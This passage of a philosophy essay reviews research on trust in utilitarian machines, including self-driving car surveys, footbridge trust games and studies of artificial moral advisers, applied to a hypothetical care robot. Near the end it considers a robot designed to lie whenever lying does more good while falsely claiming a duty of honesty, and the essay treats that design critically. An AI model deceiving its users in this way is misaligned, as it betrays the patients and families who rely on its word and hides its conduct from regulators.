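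Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) suggest one explanation in *AI in the Sky*, a study of military strikes. People may less readily see a machine as part of a social structure that could justify what it does. A pilot who holds his fire can point to his orders, for example, but people may not think of a drone as having a commander. People also shift blame from a machine to the humans involved, as participants in *Surprising judgments about robot drivers* did when they considered a trolley problem with an autonomous train. A patient who catches the care robot lying may well blame its designer.

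However, blame is a poor measure of trust, because someone can expect a robot to sacrifice one person to save four, and blame it for refusing, but still not want to be near it.

### The social dilemma of self-driving cars

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked people what a car should do and what they would buy. They ran six online surveys of US residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Its users don't necessarily represent the country.

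In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The median answer to how cars should behave was 85 on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths). The second survey, with 451 participants, varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

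In the third survey, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, in some cases with a family member. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality. But when they pictured the car sacrificing them and their relative, their median likelihood of buying it was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten others got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car to buy themselves.

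Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because each buyer is tempted to ride in a car that protects its passengers while everyone else's car minimises deaths. It has the same structure as the public goods game, in which each player does best by keeping his money while the others contribute.

Governments sometimes solve such problems by making everyone contribute, but participants disliked that idea too. Among 376 people in the fifth survey, average support for legally requiring the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario. Among 393 people in the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

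A law that makes each car safer for the public could therefore lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a month in some country, self-driving cars that protect their passengers would kill 100, and cars that minimise deaths would kill 95. If the law delays the switch by a month, 900 more people die that month. The law then saves five people a month, so it takes 15 years to make up for the delay. These numbers are invented, but the delay could easily matter more than the rule, because dilemmas of this kind are rare and ordinary crashes are common. An act-utilitarian government might then have to allow cars that don't follow act utilitarianism.

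People may act differently again when they are driving. Faulhaber and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had participants drive in virtual reality and choose between two lanes with different obstacles. The drivers generally spared as many of the virtual people as they could, and one condition involved self-sacrifice. However, nobody could really die, and a driver who sacrifices himself in a simulator might still not buy a car that would sacrifice him.

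### Do people trust someone who would push the man?

In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) studied trust between humans. They told American participants how two other people had judged the footbridge case. One would push the man because it is better to save five lives than one. The other wouldn't, because killing is "just wrong, even if it has good consequences". In the first study, 195 participants rated the one who refused as more moral and more trustworthy.

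Later studies added a trust game, in which participants could send money to one of these people. The third column below gives the result for the person who refused the sacrifice, and the fourth for the person who endorsed it.

| Case and stakes | Participants | Share of money sent to the refuser | Share sent to the endorser | Participants who preferred to play with the refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
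| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 80% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 74% |
| Trapdoor instead of a push | 101 | 67% | 56% | 65% |

The sums were tiny. In the first of these games, participants had 30 cents and sent about 19 cents to one person and 12 to the other. The trapdoor version, in which somebody drops the man onto the track by flipping a switch, tested whether people merely dislike physical violence. The gap was smaller in this version but didn't disappear.

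Participants may have trusted the refuser more partly because most of them also thought pushing the man was wrong, but agreement can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the minority who would have pushed him should have preferred the person who would do the same. They mostly showed no preference, and in the imaginary game they even expected the refuser to return more money.

In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes the worry that a consequentialist might, under some circumstances, decide to break the rule in his dealings with you. This fairly describes the care robot, which tells its patient the truth unless a lie scores higher.

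FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, records that Bostyn and Roets successfully replicated the result in 2017.

### Utilitarian advice from a machine

Myers and Everett (2025) brought the two lines of research together in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. They ran four studies in the United Kingdom with 2,604 participants, who rated human or artificial advisers on moral dilemmas.

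The first study had 1,008 participants. Each read two dilemmas and saw a different adviser's answer to each. The two advisers were either both human or both artificial. In one dilemma, the sacrifice was a means to saving others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding with it. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room with several patients to a room with one. Participants trusted the artificial advisers less than the human ones even when they gave the same advice. They trusted utilitarian advisers less when the sacrifice was a means, but more when it was a side effect.

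Participants' agreement with the advice explains part of this pattern, because 70% supported the sacrifice when it was a side effect and only 42% did when it was a means. After Myers and Everett controlled for each participant's own view, participants trusted the utilitarian adviser less in both kinds of case.

The second study, with 1,030 participants, added dilemmas about impartial help, where nobody has to kill anyone. In one, a woman can spend a week building houses for strangers or stay with her lonely mother, who is recovering from an operation. Participants again trusted the utilitarian adviser less, but the difference in these dilemmas disappeared after allowing for agreement with the advice. In the dilemmas about killing, the difference remained and was larger for human advisers than for artificial ones. Myers and Everett suggest that a machine might therefore be useful for raising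 options that a person would be afraid to mention.

Participants were also more surprised when an artificial adviser gave non-utilitarian advice. They expected machines to be utilitarian, as Malle and colleagues' participants had, but that expectation didn't make them trust a utilitarian machine.

The last study bears directly on threshold deontology, the view that a duty holds until the stakes become high enough. A gunman tells James that explosives will kill everyone in his office unless he kills a random colleague. In the original story this would save five others, and in a variant it would save about 1,000. Another variant replaced James with a woman, Julie. The 377 participants compared four advisers:

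- one always recommended the killing;
- one never did;
- one recommended it only to save the 1,000;
- one recommended it only when Julie had to decide.

Participants placed the most trust in the adviser who always refused to recommend killing, and the least in the one who changed its answer for Julie. Trust in the adviser with a threshold fell in between and did not differ significantly from trust in the one who always recommended killing. Yet participants agreed with the threshold adviser's answers about as much as with those of the adviser who always refused. If a designer lets the care robot lie only when a life is at stake, patients might lose some trust in it even though they approve of every decision it makes.

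When asked which adviser was most likely to be artificial, 48.5% picked the one who always recommended the killing.

### Does it depend on the robot's job?

People distrust utilitarians more in some roles than in others. Myers and Everett describe an experiment that Everett and others ran during the Covid-19 pandemic with about 23,000 participants in 22 countries. Leaders lost trust if they endorsed harming some people for the greater good, for instance by making tracing devices compulsory. They gained trust if they wanted to send medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good. An earlier study found that people think someone this impartial makes a better political leader but a worse friend.

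A robot that divides medicine among hospitals resembles the leader, so people might trust it more for counting everybody equally. The care robot is closer to the friend, and its patient may not want it to treat him as one person among thousands.

A chatbot's manner may also affect how people judge its advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment with warm and competent chatbots. People tended to find the warm one more trustworthy when little was at stake. When the stakes were high, they credited the competent one with more moral agency, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice, though this doesn't necessarily mean they wanted to follow its moral decisions.

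Nearly all of this evidence comes from people reading about emergencies on a screen. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an older experiment that is closer to the care robot's situation, in which a physical robot called Robovie lied to students about how many items they had found in a scavenger hunt. Many became upset and argued with it. Most held it morally accountable, though less than they would a human. A patient might forgive a lie told for his health more easily than one about a game, but he would probably not treat it as a malfunction.

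### The argument from distrust

An act utilitarian can't dismiss these reactions, because distrust affects how much good a robot does. Suppose 800 of 1,000 families would accept a care robot with a duty never to lie, and 300 would accept one that is known to lie whenever lying does more good. Each patient refuses a walk every morning. The units per patient come from the earlier example of the thousand robots.

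| Robot | Families who accept it | Units per patient | Total each morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a duty never to lie | 800 | 3 | 2,400 |
| Is openly utilitarian | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Is utilitarian but claims to have the duty | 800 | 6 | 4,800 |

Distrust reduces the good that the openly utilitarian robot does, because most families refuse it and the patients who do get one don't believe what it says. If the designer has to choose between the first two robots, act utilitarianism requires her to install the duty. But the third robot produces the highest total utility, and to build it she would have to deceive every family that buys one.

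Sidgwick took this reasoning further than most utilitarians would like, concluding that his own view, that secrecy can sometimes make a wrong action right, should itself stay fairly secret. Philosophers call a doctrine that only an enlightened few may know about *esoteric morality*. Bernard Williams mocked it as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it lets an elite manage everybody else with rules that the elite doesn't believe in.

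A utilitarian has practical reasons to avoid the disguise. If discovery put the third robot in the position of the second, the secret would have to last at least 47 of 100 mornings for the disguise to do better than honesty. The designer would also have to deceive regulators and any engineer who read the robot's logs. She would harm the makers of robots that do have the duty, because people use a refusal to lie or kill as evidence of how somebody will treat them, and it stops being good evidence once a robot that calculates can imitate it.

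A good enough disguise might avoid all of these problems. Someone who thinks deception is wrong in itself can object more simply that the robot the families agreed to doesn't exist.

A designer may also be tempted to have her robot say that it found a decision hard. In a study of 292 participants by Everett and colleagues, people judged someone who endorsed pushing the man less harshly when he said the decision had been very difficult, though they didn't send him significantly more money. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz similarly suggest that a robot may have to show people that it values things before they will trust it. The robot can honestly tell the patient that it weighs his wish to know the truth if it does so, but it is deceiving him again if it hesitates only to improve its ratings.

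The designer could avoid deception by giving the robot a real duty to be honest and telling families that she did so because honest robots do more good. Families might trust it less than a robot whose maker thinks lying is simply wrong, since the designer might remove the duty in an update if her estimates changed. Myers and Everett's advisers defended their refusals to kill by saying that killing is wrong, so we can't tell from the results how people would react to a refusal based on the total good.

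### Could the distrust be mistaken?

A utilitarian can reply that unpopularity doesn't refute utilitarianism. Myers and Everett similarly distinguish advisers whom people trust from advisers who deserve trust. They worry that developers might make their machines less utilitarian to please users, even where this makes the advice worse. A utilitarian would accept worse advice if enough additional people followed it.

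The distrust may also be temporary. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that they surveyed the public when the issue was very new and that opinion might change. Sidgwick thought the need for secrecy would vanish in a society of enlightened utilitarians, because people there would have no reason to expect others to act on different principles. If distrust is likely to fade, a designer should weigh only the harm it does in the meantime against the effort of explaining her robot to the public.

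Whether explanation would help depends on whether people's objection rests on a mistake. If a car must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians, someone equally likely to be any of the 11 people has a 1-in-11 chance of dying if the car minimises deaths, and a 10-in-11 chance if it protects its passenger. These numbers could correct a buyer who thinks that cars that minimise deaths are more dangerous for people in general. But a buyer who wants everyone else to have such a car, while her own protects her, is not mistaken about her own safety.

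The care robot's patient may not be mistaken either. If he suspects that an act-utilitarian robot would lie to him whenever lying increased total utility, he is right, and a clearer explanation of the robot would only confirm his suspicion.
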